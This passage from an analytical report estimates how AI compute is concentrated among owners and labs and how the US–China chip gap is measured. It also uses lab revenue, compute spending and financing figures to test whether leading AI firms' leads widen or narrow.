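The other 29% belongs to many companies, most of which the database doesn't list separately. If none of them owns more than Oracle, they add at most 0.29 × 0.05 = 0.015 to the index. The index is therefore between 0.12 and 0.14, the same as if seven or eight companies owned equal shares of all the chips. Treating the 29% as one owner would add 0.084 and make ownership look much more concentrated than it is.

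The five companies' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. To compare that with other gaps, treat the five as the leader and everyone else as the follower:

gap = ln(share ÷ (1 − share))

The gap rose from 0.53 to 0.90 in 1.75 years, or by 0.21 a year. Another Epoch AI summary puts the same five companies' share at about two-thirds of the total, up from about 60%, which makes the latest gap 0.69. The two estimates of the latest gap differ by 0.2, so taking the starting share from one source and the final share from the other could overstate or understate growth by about a year's worth.

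Picking the five largest owners at the end of a period can also bias the trend, because it favors companies that grew fast during that period. Picking them by their size at the start is safer.

The series ends with 2025 because the first figures for 2026 weren't final when Epoch calculated the shares. Later evidence is mixed. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to smaller customers grew faster than its sales to the five giants. But Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Shipments in the later quarter came to 2 million H100e, or 40% of the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of those chips may belong to Anthropic, which planned to buy TPUs in 2026.

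### How the estimates assign chips

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power but doesn't publish a list of its customers. It discloses roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest ones. Epoch AI divides that share among companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the companies' capital spending. It assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers. For AMD's chips, it relies mainly on estimates from 2024 that most went to Meta and Microsoft.

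Nvidia's disclosures are easy to misread because the customer categories change. For most of 2025, "large cloud service providers", which presumably excluded Meta, made up about half of its data center revenue. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers", now including Meta, made up slightly more than half. Counting Meta in both periods, the five companies' share fell from nearly 60% to perhaps 53%, even though the reported figures were almost the same.

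Using capital spending to estimate chip ownership also makes it harder to measure how strongly spending widens the hardware gap. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11% in 2024. Epoch raised this to about 13% for 2025, because otherwise chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's fast-growing investment, which seemed unlikely. The adjustment is sensible, but it builds an assumed link between spending and chips into the ownership figures, and any estimate of spending's effect based on those figures would partly reflect that assumption.

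Timing and legal ownership cause other errors. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not run until weeks or months later. Outside investors own parts of some data centers that the database assigns to a technology company.

Some of the uncertainty about how much computing power each company owns cancels out when you compare companies. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch estimates, Microsoft and Meta both own more, and the ratio between them barely changes. Their separate error ranges therefore overstate the uncertainty about which company owns more.

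### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so they barely show up in ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading American labs use, mostly from disclosures about electric power, cloud bills and data centers.

| Lab | Million H100e in use, December 2025 (90% interval) | Owned by the lab or its parent |
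|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | about 5.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | about 2.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | most of what it uses |

Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100 chips, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used only about a third of that capacity. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs search features and chooses which ads and videos people see. Meta's recommendation systems used about half of its chips in mid-2025. Google ranks far ahead of other owners, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI use amounts of computing power too similar to rank.

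The five labs' share of AI computing power has to be calculated from the chips that were running, not all the chips sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100e were operational at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The labs' 6.1 million H100e are 38% of the total in the first case and 51% in the second. The article itself, written in May with rougher figures, concluded that the five probably had less than half.

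With a total of 16 million, the five labs contribute only 0.03 to a Herfindahl index of users. The remaining users could raise it to at most 0.06 if none was larger than SpaceXAI, so use was much less concentrated than ownership. An index calculated among the five labs alone would be 0.22, so a published index is hard to interpret unless readers know which users it covers.

Renting can quickly change the gap between users of computing power without changing the gap between owners. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceXAI all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips. The deal moved the use of this computing power from one lab to its rival without changing who owned it.

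Which count to use depends on the parameter. For λx, it is the compute a lab has for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, so its research compute grew more slowly than its total. For learning from users, the compute that serves customers matters more, and the count should include chips that cloud companies use to run a lab's models for their own clients. Including the chips Microsoft uses this way would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. Ownership determines who collects the rent and who could refuse to renew a lease.

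### From a share to a rate

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total about tripled in 2025. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and keep quadrupling their compute while the world's keeps tripling. After t years,

share = 0.20 × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) = 2.4 years and passes 100% after 5.6, which is impossible. The extrapolation fails sooner, after 4.2 years, when the two labs would have two of every three chips. Quadrupling would then give them eight out of a new total of nine, leaving everyone else with one chip, the same as before. From then on, all other users would have to give up chips.

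It is safer to project each group's growth separately. For the world's compute to triple in the first year, everyone else's must grow 2.75-fold. If both groups kept growing at their own rates, the gap between them would widen by ln(4 ÷ 2.75) = 0.37 a year, and the share would never reach 100%.

| Years | Labs quadruple, world triples | Labs quadruple, others grow 2.75-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
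| 2.4 | 40% | 38% |
| 5 | 84% | 62% |
| 10 | 355% | 91% |

Even the second projection requires the world's total computing power to grow ever faster, until it almost quadruples each year. Total spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks computing power could grow that fast only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy. But the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant.

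If chip production can't keep up, growth in the leading labs' computing power must eventually slow to the world's rate, and their share will level off. That wouldn't be evidence of a negative λ, because the gap can widen while the share looks nearly flat. If the share rises from 90% to 99%, the gap rises from 2.2 to 4.6.

### Whether size itself brings growth

A rising share can come from λ or from an outside advantage. To separate them, compare many companies and ask whether those that started out larger grew faster:

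growth = α + b × ln(initial size) + error

Growth is the yearly change in the logarithm of a company's compute, and α is the growth common to all companies. A leader's expected growth minus a follower's is b times the gap between them, so b estimates λ.

A small lab can grow very quickly for a few years because investors are paying for its chips, which would make b look negative even if size were a real advantage. Adding each company's new outside funding, relative to its compute budget, as a variable shows how growth depends on size among companies with similar funding. But investors may fund a lab because it is large, in which case the funding is part of the feedback and shouldn't be controlled for. Both versions are worth running. If b is positive without the funding variable and near zero with it, size helps mainly by attracting investors, and the feedback could stop when they lose interest.

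Epoch's estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips are detailed enough for a small example. The table shows the share of Nvidia's data center revenue that came from each company.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | 0.17 |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | 0.12 |
| Google | 8% | 9% | 0.12 |
| Oracle | 5% | 7.5% | 0.41 |

The fitted b is −0.24, so the smaller buyers were catching up. Without Oracle, b is only −0.12. Oracle grew so fast partly because it was building data centers for OpenAI, which depended on outside investors, so its growth isn't good evidence that small owners catch up on their own. Random errors in the 2024 shares also push b down, because a company whose share was underestimated in 2024 will seem to grow faster than it did.

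I wouldn't draw conclusions about the regime from five companies and one year. Google, the largest owner, looks small in this table because nearly four-fifths of its computing power is in its own TPUs. A useful regression would need total compute for perhaps twenty or thirty companies over several years, and public data don't yet cover that many companies.

Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, and its compute spending is growing faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. Two companies are too few to show whether the difference comes from size or from something else, such as how well Anthropic's coding products sell.

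### The United States and China

Three ways of measuring the national gap give quite different answers.

| Method | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' home country, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% | about 14 | 2.6 |
| Customs records and domestic production, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 | 2.0 |
| Location of known computing clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 | 1.6 |

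All three come from Epoch AI. The cluster figures are the oldest and come from its data on AI supercomputers. The ownership method counts an American company's data center in Europe as American, while the other two count data centers by location. Someone who switched from the cluster data to the ownership data would see the gap jump by 1.0 even if no chips had moved.

The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, which adds further error. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each had about the computing power of one H100, they would raise the total owned by Chinese companies, roughly one million H100e, by almost half. The gap would shrink by 0.37, and the ratio would still be about ten.

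Trade statistics are one way to detect these chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, as Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Renting is harder to detect. A Chinese company that rents chips in another country doesn't import them, so its use of them appears in none of the three measures.

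Researchers can use satellite images to compare individual data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on the roofs of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. From the heat those units could remove, they estimated how much power the servers could use. They then estimated which Huawei chips had been on sale early enough to be installed there. They put the site's computing power at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much, with a range of 8 to 31 times when only the uncertainty about Horinger is included.

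Horinger is one of China's largest sites, though two others may be slightly larger. Comparing the largest sites helps estimate how big a training run each country can do in one place, but it doesn't measure each country's total computing power, because a country could have as many chips as another and spread them over more buildings.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, growing about 1.6-fold a year. The record for the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than tripling each year. If both trends continued, the ratio between the two sites' computing power would about double each year (an increase of about 0.7 in its natural log). But an outside disadvantage could be the entire cause. China has plenty of energy, and Somala and Bye (2026) argue in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*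 that Huawei has struggled to catch up because export controls limit its most important ways of producing more computing power.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip needs, to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Memory supply alone would overstate how fast Huawei is catching up, so anyone tracking the gap should measure total computing power.

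A policy decision could change the national gap faster than any of these trends. In November, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so releasing them would have raised China's stock at the end of 2025 by about 60% and cut the gap by 0.47. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a larger case, in which the United States exports three million H200s in a year, giving China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

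Neither decision would reveal the sign of λ, because governments would have moved the gap from outside, but what happens to the gap afterwards could. Suppose a single delivery narrows the gap by 0.47. In a stabilizing regime, that effect fades. If half of the narrowing has disappeared after two years, compared with the trend before the delivery, λ is ln(0.5) ÷ 2, or about −0.35. In a runaway regime, the early boost would compound, and China would gain more than the delivery itself gave it. The comparison works only if chip export rules don't change again after the delivery, and they rarely stay the same for two years.

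### How to tell whether hardware binds

Rental prices are the best single sign of a shortage. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the hourly price of a given chip should normally fall. But it rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 was to cost up to $15 billion a year, more than the company had spent on all its compute in 2025. A leading lab that pays this much for a rival's chips probably can't get enough elsewhere. Prices in long contracts react slowly, so a monitor should track the price of new rentals.

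Waiting times help identify what is scarce. In a March 2025 statement collected by the investor Tunguz, Oracle's chief executive said the company was turning customers away or scheduling them for later. That October, Microsoft's chief executive described a different shortage, of buildings with power for chips the company already had, so more chips would not have helped. Executives raising money for data centers have a reason to emphasize shortages, so their statements are weaker evidence than prices.

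One sign of rationing is that sellers limit customers instead of raising prices. Some developers see usage limits and blocked third-party tools as signs of a compute shortage, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. But a company might also impose limits to stop heavy users from costing more than they pay. Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded what it could make, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

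Researchers can also compare supply and demand directly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's supply, could generate 20 billion tokens a second with a large open-weight model if requests were short. For the very long requests typical of agents, they could generate only 500 million. Demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold.

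If all requests were short, spare capacity would run out after a year and a half at the top of that demand range and after more than four years at the bottom. If they were all long, demand might already have exceeded supply. Hardware can therefore be scarce for agents while it is plentiful for ordinary chatbots, and agents matter more for automating research.

The most direct test of whether hardware is limiting AI use is to watch what happens when a large data center opens. If it was, the new capacity fills quickly and usage limits loosen; otherwise, chips stand idle or rental prices fall. Labs know this from their own records, and outsiders can compare data center opening dates with changes in published limits and prices.

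The threshold for binding hardware applies when hardware limits the leader's deployment, so the measurements have to show where a shortage is as well as whether one exists. A shortage only in China would be an outside disadvantage for the follower. In 2026, the rise in rental prices and Anthropic's purchases indicate that hardware was limiting the leading American labs too. While that lasts, the regime among those labs depends on how much of their income they spend on new hardware and how quickly rivals build their own.

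## Measure how AI revenue is reinvested

A lab with more revenue than its rivals can buy more chips, which can bring in still more revenue. The most obvious measure of this loop is the reinvestment share, the part of AI revenue that a company spends on further compute and research, which mainly determines how fast the loop runs. Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on how revenue per unit of compute changes as a company grows.

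### Where growth in compute comes from

Over a year, for any company,

growth of compute stock = reinvested revenue ÷ stock + outside funding ÷ stock − depreciation

with everything in dollars at current chip prices. Take a company with $100 million of chips and $40 million of revenue. It spends $30 million of that revenue and $40 million from investors on new chips, and its old chips lose 20% of their value. Its stock grows by 30% + 40% − 20% = 50%.

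This company has spent $70 million on chips, or 175% of its revenue. A share above 100% is possible only with outside money, so it reflects the revenue investors expect later, not whether the loop pays for itself. If investors stopped funding the company, its growth would fall from 50% to 10%. Even a share below 100% doesn't prove that the loop is self-financing, because the company also has to pay its staff and other bills.

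For a lab that rents its chips, the stock in the identity is the set of chips under contract, and depreciation is the expiry of contracts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so its chips stay in its fleet for several years. Most of its compute bill is rent on chips it already had, so the total bill overstates its spending on growth. The bill also lags behind decisions, because a contract for a data center that opens in 2028 adds nothing to expenses until then.

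### The share sets the speed, ε sets the direction

Suppose revenue grows as compute, C, to the power ε (epsilon):

revenue = A × C^ε

This comparison assumes that A is the same for every company, every company reinvests the same share of its revenue, and none has outside funding. If ε is 1, doubling compute doubles revenue, so the leader and follower grow equally fast. If ε is below 1, each unit of compute earns less at a larger company.

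A leader with four times the follower's compute reinvests 4^(ε−1) times as much per unit of stock as the follower does. If the follower's reinvestment adds 50% a year to its stock, the leader's adds 38% when ε is 0.8, and the gap closes. When ε is 1.1, the leader's adds 57% and the gap widens. The reinvestment share is the same in both cases. Depreciation doesn't affect the comparison if both companies' chips lose value at the same rate.

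For small gaps, this loop contributes

λ = i × (ε − 1)

where i is yearly reinvestment per unit of stock. With i at 0.5, λ is −0.1 when ε is 0.8 and +0.05 when ε is 1.1. Doubling the reinvestment share doubles i, so the gap closes or widens twice as fast, but the sign of λ stays the same.

The assumption of equal shares is strong, because some costs don't grow with a company's size. A small lab needs nearly as many good researchers as a large one to design a competitive model. Suppose the follower has one unit of compute and revenue of 1, the leader has four units of compute, and each lab must spend 0.5 on research staff before it can buy chips. The follower has 0.5 left, which increases its compute by 50%. With ε at 0.8, the leader earns 4^0.8 = 3.03 and has 2.53 left, which increases its compute by 63%. The leader now pulls away even though ε is below 1, because it can reinvest 83% of its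 revenue and the follower only 50%.

If the reinvestment share itself rises with compute to the power η (eta), the gap widens when

ε + η > 1

In the example, η is about 0.37 and the sum is 1.17. This advantage fades as both labs grow, unless the fixed cost of staying competitive rises as fast as their revenue.

Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues that increasing returns are built into the way companies develop AI, because bigger models reward whoever has the most capital, data and infrastructure. In this report's terms, that would mean ε + η is above 1. High entry costs don't establish this, because the companies already in the market could still converge even if new ones are kept out. Moggi also warns that high revenue per employee at AI companies may reflect pricing power more than output. The same applies to revenue per chip. Revenue from pricing power buys as much hardware as any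 other revenue while it lasts, but a rival's price cut can remove it quickly.

### What the labs earn and spend

Anthropic's accounts became public when it filed to sell shares in October 2026, and an amended filing a week later added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's quarterly revenue. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, gives the company's spending on compute and infrastructure.

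OpenAI's figures are less reliable because it hasn't filed anything comparable. Its 2025 accounts leaked, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. For the third quarter of 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on a person familiar with the figures. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The table spreads that sum evenly over the year, although actual spending probably rose each quarter.

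| Lab and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute spending ($ billion) | Compute spending ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–September 2025 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 172% |
| Anthropic, first quarter 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% |
| Anthropic, second quarter 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% |
| Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | about 17 | about 130% |
| OpenAI, third quarter 2026 | 10 | about 12.5 | about 125% |

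Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its revenue has grown even faster than that spending, so compute spending has fallen below 100% of revenue. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its revenue was therefore covering its current bills. OpenAI still depended on investors. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). A loss of that size implies that it spent more than $2 for each dollar of revenue.

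### Present customers and future models

The ratios in the table overstate the share of revenue that labs reinvest, because part of the compute spending goes to serving current customers. That part is a cost of sales, and it helps future models only through what labs learn from how customers use the current ones.

Research compute goes into training runs and experiments for later models. Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so it cost roughly $8 billion, or 64% of revenue. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, about 90% of its revenue. Both amounts are below revenue, but they don't include staff costs.

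No such split is available for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. If research took 40% to 60% of its compute, Anthropic spent 23% to 35% of its revenue on research compute. Researchers' salaries also belong in the reinvestment share, but salespeople's don't.

Another measure of reinvestment is the increase in the compute bill alone. Anthropic's bill rose by $4.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, equal to 25% of third-quarter revenue. This measure is closer to what the identity requires for a company that rents its compute, but it counts higher prices as growth in compute. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term contracts, which the company says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A shortage therefore weakens the reinvestment loop because each dollar buys less compute, and the effect is largest for labs that have to buy at short notice.

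### Why two labs can't reveal ε

The simplest estimate of ε compares two labs at the same date:

ε = ln(revenue ratio) ÷ ln(compute ratio)

In 2025, OpenAI had 2.85 times Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that it used 1.46 times as much compute at the end of that year, which gives an ε of 2.8. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's compute bill was about 1.27 times Anthropic's but its revenue was only 0.59 times as large, which gives an ε of −2.2. Neither value is useful evidence about scale, because Anthropic's products sold much better in 2026 than in 2025.

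Following one lab over time doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's revenue grew as its compute spending to the power 1.8 from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and to the power 0.67 from the second to the third. Better models, new customers and price changes all affected revenue in those months. Price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million of revenue between the second quarter and the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A lab can also raise its revenue per chip for a while by moving chips from research to serving customers.

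The price of compute matters just as much. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, and Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, then its third-quarter spending bought about $8.2 billion of compute at long-term prices instead of $9.9 billion. That raises the exponent from 0.67, which suggests a closing gap, to 0.99, which suggests a nearly constant one. The short-term price is unpublished, so the available figures may not be enough to tell which is right.

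More labs would help, but not as much as one might hope. Suppose an analyst has 20 companies whose compute differs by a standard deviation of 1 in log terms, and revenue at a given size typically varies by a factor of two. The standard error of ε is then

0.69 ÷ (1 × √20) ≈ 0.15

so the 95% interval is about 0.3 on either side. An estimate of 0.95 would be compatible with both 0.8 and 1.1. The analyst also needs to measure η, the change in the reinvestment share with size, and only a few AI companies publish the accounts for that.

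Construction delays offer a better test. Labs usually buy compute because they expect demand, so the correlation between compute and revenue exaggerates the effect of compute. But when a data center opens six months late because its power connection wasn't ready, the delay has little to do with demand. If a lab then has 20% less compute than planned, and its revenue falls 16% short of the forecast it made before the delay, ε is ln(0.84) ÷ ln(0.80) = 0.78. Comparing such cases at small and large labs would show whether ε changes with size.

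Even this test has limits. While labs are turning customers away, an additional chip earns almost as much as the last one, which pushes ε toward 1. Once chips are plentiful, a lab has to find new uses or cut prices to use them all, so ε should fall. The test also measures only what existing models can earn. Compute used for research brings in revenue later, if it makes the lab's next model better than its rivals'.

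### Who pays for the hardware

Companies that own data centers spend far more than AI labs pay them in rent. Bogaart and colleagues report that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The trend implies $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August, about a seventh of the capital spending implied for 2026.

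Adding these sums to the labs' compute bills would count some chips twice. When Anthropic rents a chip that Google bought, the purchase appears in Google's capital spending and the rent in Anthropic's expenses. The rent also doesn't have to match the spending in any one year, because a chip bought in 2026 earns rent for several years. But most of the money for this spending must come from the cloud companies' other businesses and from borrowing. How much they spend per dollar of AI revenue depends on what they expect AI to earn, as does a share above 100% at a lab.

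A renter can appear to finance itself because another company has borrowed on its behalf. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction program when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. About $15 billion of that debt pays for five data centers, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company that rents the buildings for Anthropic stops paying.

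The other $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors lend to a company set up for this one deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip supplier Broadcom backs $30 billion of the loans. Most of the backed debt, $24 billion, carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without backing carries 8.5%. Broadcom's support is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion, since lenders with backing are also first in line for repayment.

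A company's own size may not determine how cheaply it can fund compute. Google competes with Anthropic in models, but it backs Anthropic with its own credit because it profits when more of its chips are in use. This narrows the gap between labs in how much compute they can use, but also strengthens Google's position as an owner of compute.

Some of the outside funding also returns to the investor. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a deal in which Amazon invested $5 billion, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's compute over ten years. The $5 billion is outside funding in Anthropic's version of the identity, but a transfer when the two companies are counted together. Neither the investment nor Amazon's resulting revenue is evidence that outside customers want more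 AI.

OpenAI told investors in April that its compute capacity was its advantage over Anthropic. If investors give more money per unit of compute to labs that already have more compute, funding adds to λ. A monitor can check this by dividing each lab's new funding by its existing compute. Equal amounts per unit leave the gap unchanged, so funding widens a larger lab's lead only if that lab raises more per unit, not just more in total.

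### What the fall in AI shares tested

The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A fall like this is a natural test of the outside-funding term, because it changes investors' willingness to pay without directly changing how much a chip earns.

Anthropic had little trouble raising money. It raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering that November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day 17% above the sale price while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. The company itself, rather than earlier investors, sold almost all of the shares, so most of the money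 was available for compute. It would pay for about two years of compute at the third quarter's rate.

But Anthropic has promised to spend much more than it does now. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, roughly four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Another $378 billion is due from then until the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $68 billion a year, Anthropic could cover the shortfall from its reserves for a few years, but after that it would again depend on new funding.

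OpenAI is more exposed to a loss of outside funding. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had delayed its public share sale until 2027. If outside funding stopped and it had no reserves, it would have to cut its costs by about half to match its third-quarter revenue.

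The cloud companies' borrowing could spread trouble at one company to others. The Bank of England warned in November that finance for AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, almost two-fifths of their projected capital spending, although some of the bonds may replace older debt. The backing for Anthropic's chips illustrates the Bank's concern. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion, probably just as demand for its chips was falling.

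If funding were lost, growth in compute would slow only after a delay. Lenders have already committed the money for Anthropic's TPUs and release it in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, with some $24 billion due by summer 2027. Chips could therefore keep arriving for a year after investors stopped agreeing to new deals. To detect a funding freeze early, a monitor should track new loans, their interest rates and delays to planned data centers.

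The most useful comparison is between how much of each lab's growth outside money was paying for before the fall and how much each lab slows afterward. If investors funded 40 percentage points of a lab's growth, and its growth drops by about that much after they withdraw, its earlier lead came from an outside advantage. If it keeps growing, it must have found the money in its own revenue or cut other costs. The test is incomplete so far because the lab that least needed outside money also raised the most in the fall.

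### Whether a bust would help the largest firms

Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a market fall could widen gaps, even though the largest companies have spent the most on AI. He warns that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

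The identity helps explain how that could happen. Companies that rely on outside funding stop growing or fail, and their data centers come up for sale when few others can afford them. A leader with its own profits buys them cheaply, so each dollar it reinvests adds more compute. For example, if a leader has four units of compute and two followers have one each, buying one follower's unit raises its lead over the other from fourfold to fivefold, which increases the log gap by 0.22.

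That step alone would be a temporary outside advantage. It would be evidence of feedback if a larger company's size gave it better access to money in each downturn, which then let it buy a larger share of whatever was for sale. Anthropic's share sale fits Wheeler's argument, since investors kept funding a leading lab in a falling market. But it doesn't show that smaller labs had more difficulty raising money, or that any leading lab has bought a failing rival.

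Several observations would count against him:

- The largest firms cut their spending more than smaller ones, because they have the most debt or the most long-term commitments. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments would be a burden if demand fell and a smaller rival could rent the same chips at half the price.
- Bankrupt companies' chips go mostly to smaller labs, new companies or cloud companies that rent them to anyone. Lower rental prices would then help followers catch up.
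- Interest rates rise as much for the leaders as for the followers.
- Regulators block the leaders' acquisitions, and the assets stay in competitors' hands.

Researchers should measure the gap again a few years after the bust. If the leader's share rises during the bust but falls back once funding returns, λ is negative, and the bust only interrupted the catch-up.

### From company accounts to μ

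In Sytsma's RAND model, μ is how much an income lead widens the hardware gap between two blocs. The share of revenue a company reinvests isn't an estimate of μ. If every company in both blocs doubles its share, total investment doubles, but the hardware gap changes only to the extent that the blocs differ in investment per unit of existing hardware.

An analyst has to combine company accounts to measure a bloc, because payments such as Anthropic's rent to Google and Amazon's investment in Anthropic stay within the United States. Combining the accounts also cancels out gains that one American lab makes at another's expense. If a larger American lab takes customers from a smaller one, revenue per unit of compute rises at the first and falls at the second, so ε looks high when estimated across companies, even though the country's total revenue from the same chips may not have changed. Estimating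 ε for blocs therefore requires a new calculation from each bloc's total AI income and total compute.

Foreign money counts. According to Sacra's profile, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, so savings from Singapore helped pay for American compute. Such money is part of μ if it comes because the United States earns more from AI. If it would come anyway, for instance because American law protects investors, it belongs in ψ, the outside advantage in hardware.

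An analyst could estimate μ by measuring how the hardware gap's growth responds to changes in the income gap. If the income gap widens by 0.2 and the hardware gap then grows 0.06 a year faster than its earlier trend, μ is 0.3. Export controls complicate this for the United States and China. American companies can spend extra income on more Nvidia chips, but Chinese companies can't buy the chips that the American government won't let Nvidia sell. A rise in American income would therefore widen the hardware gap more than an equal rise in Chinese income would narrow it, so a separate μ has to be estimated for each country while the controls remain.

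## Measure how long rankings of AI firms and countries last

Rank persistence is the degree to which the order of firms or countries at one date predicts their order later. Measuring it takes far less data than estimating μ, because it only requires knowing who was ahead of whom on two dates. Rankings are useful only alongside tests of how the gaps themselves change, because a leader can stay first, or rivals can take turns in the lead, whether the gap is runaway or stable.

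### Three statistics

The usual measures of how long rankings last are the rank correlation between two dates, the yearly turnover of the top five, and how long a leader stays first. The table ranks seven companies by their best model's score on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the end of May in two successive years.

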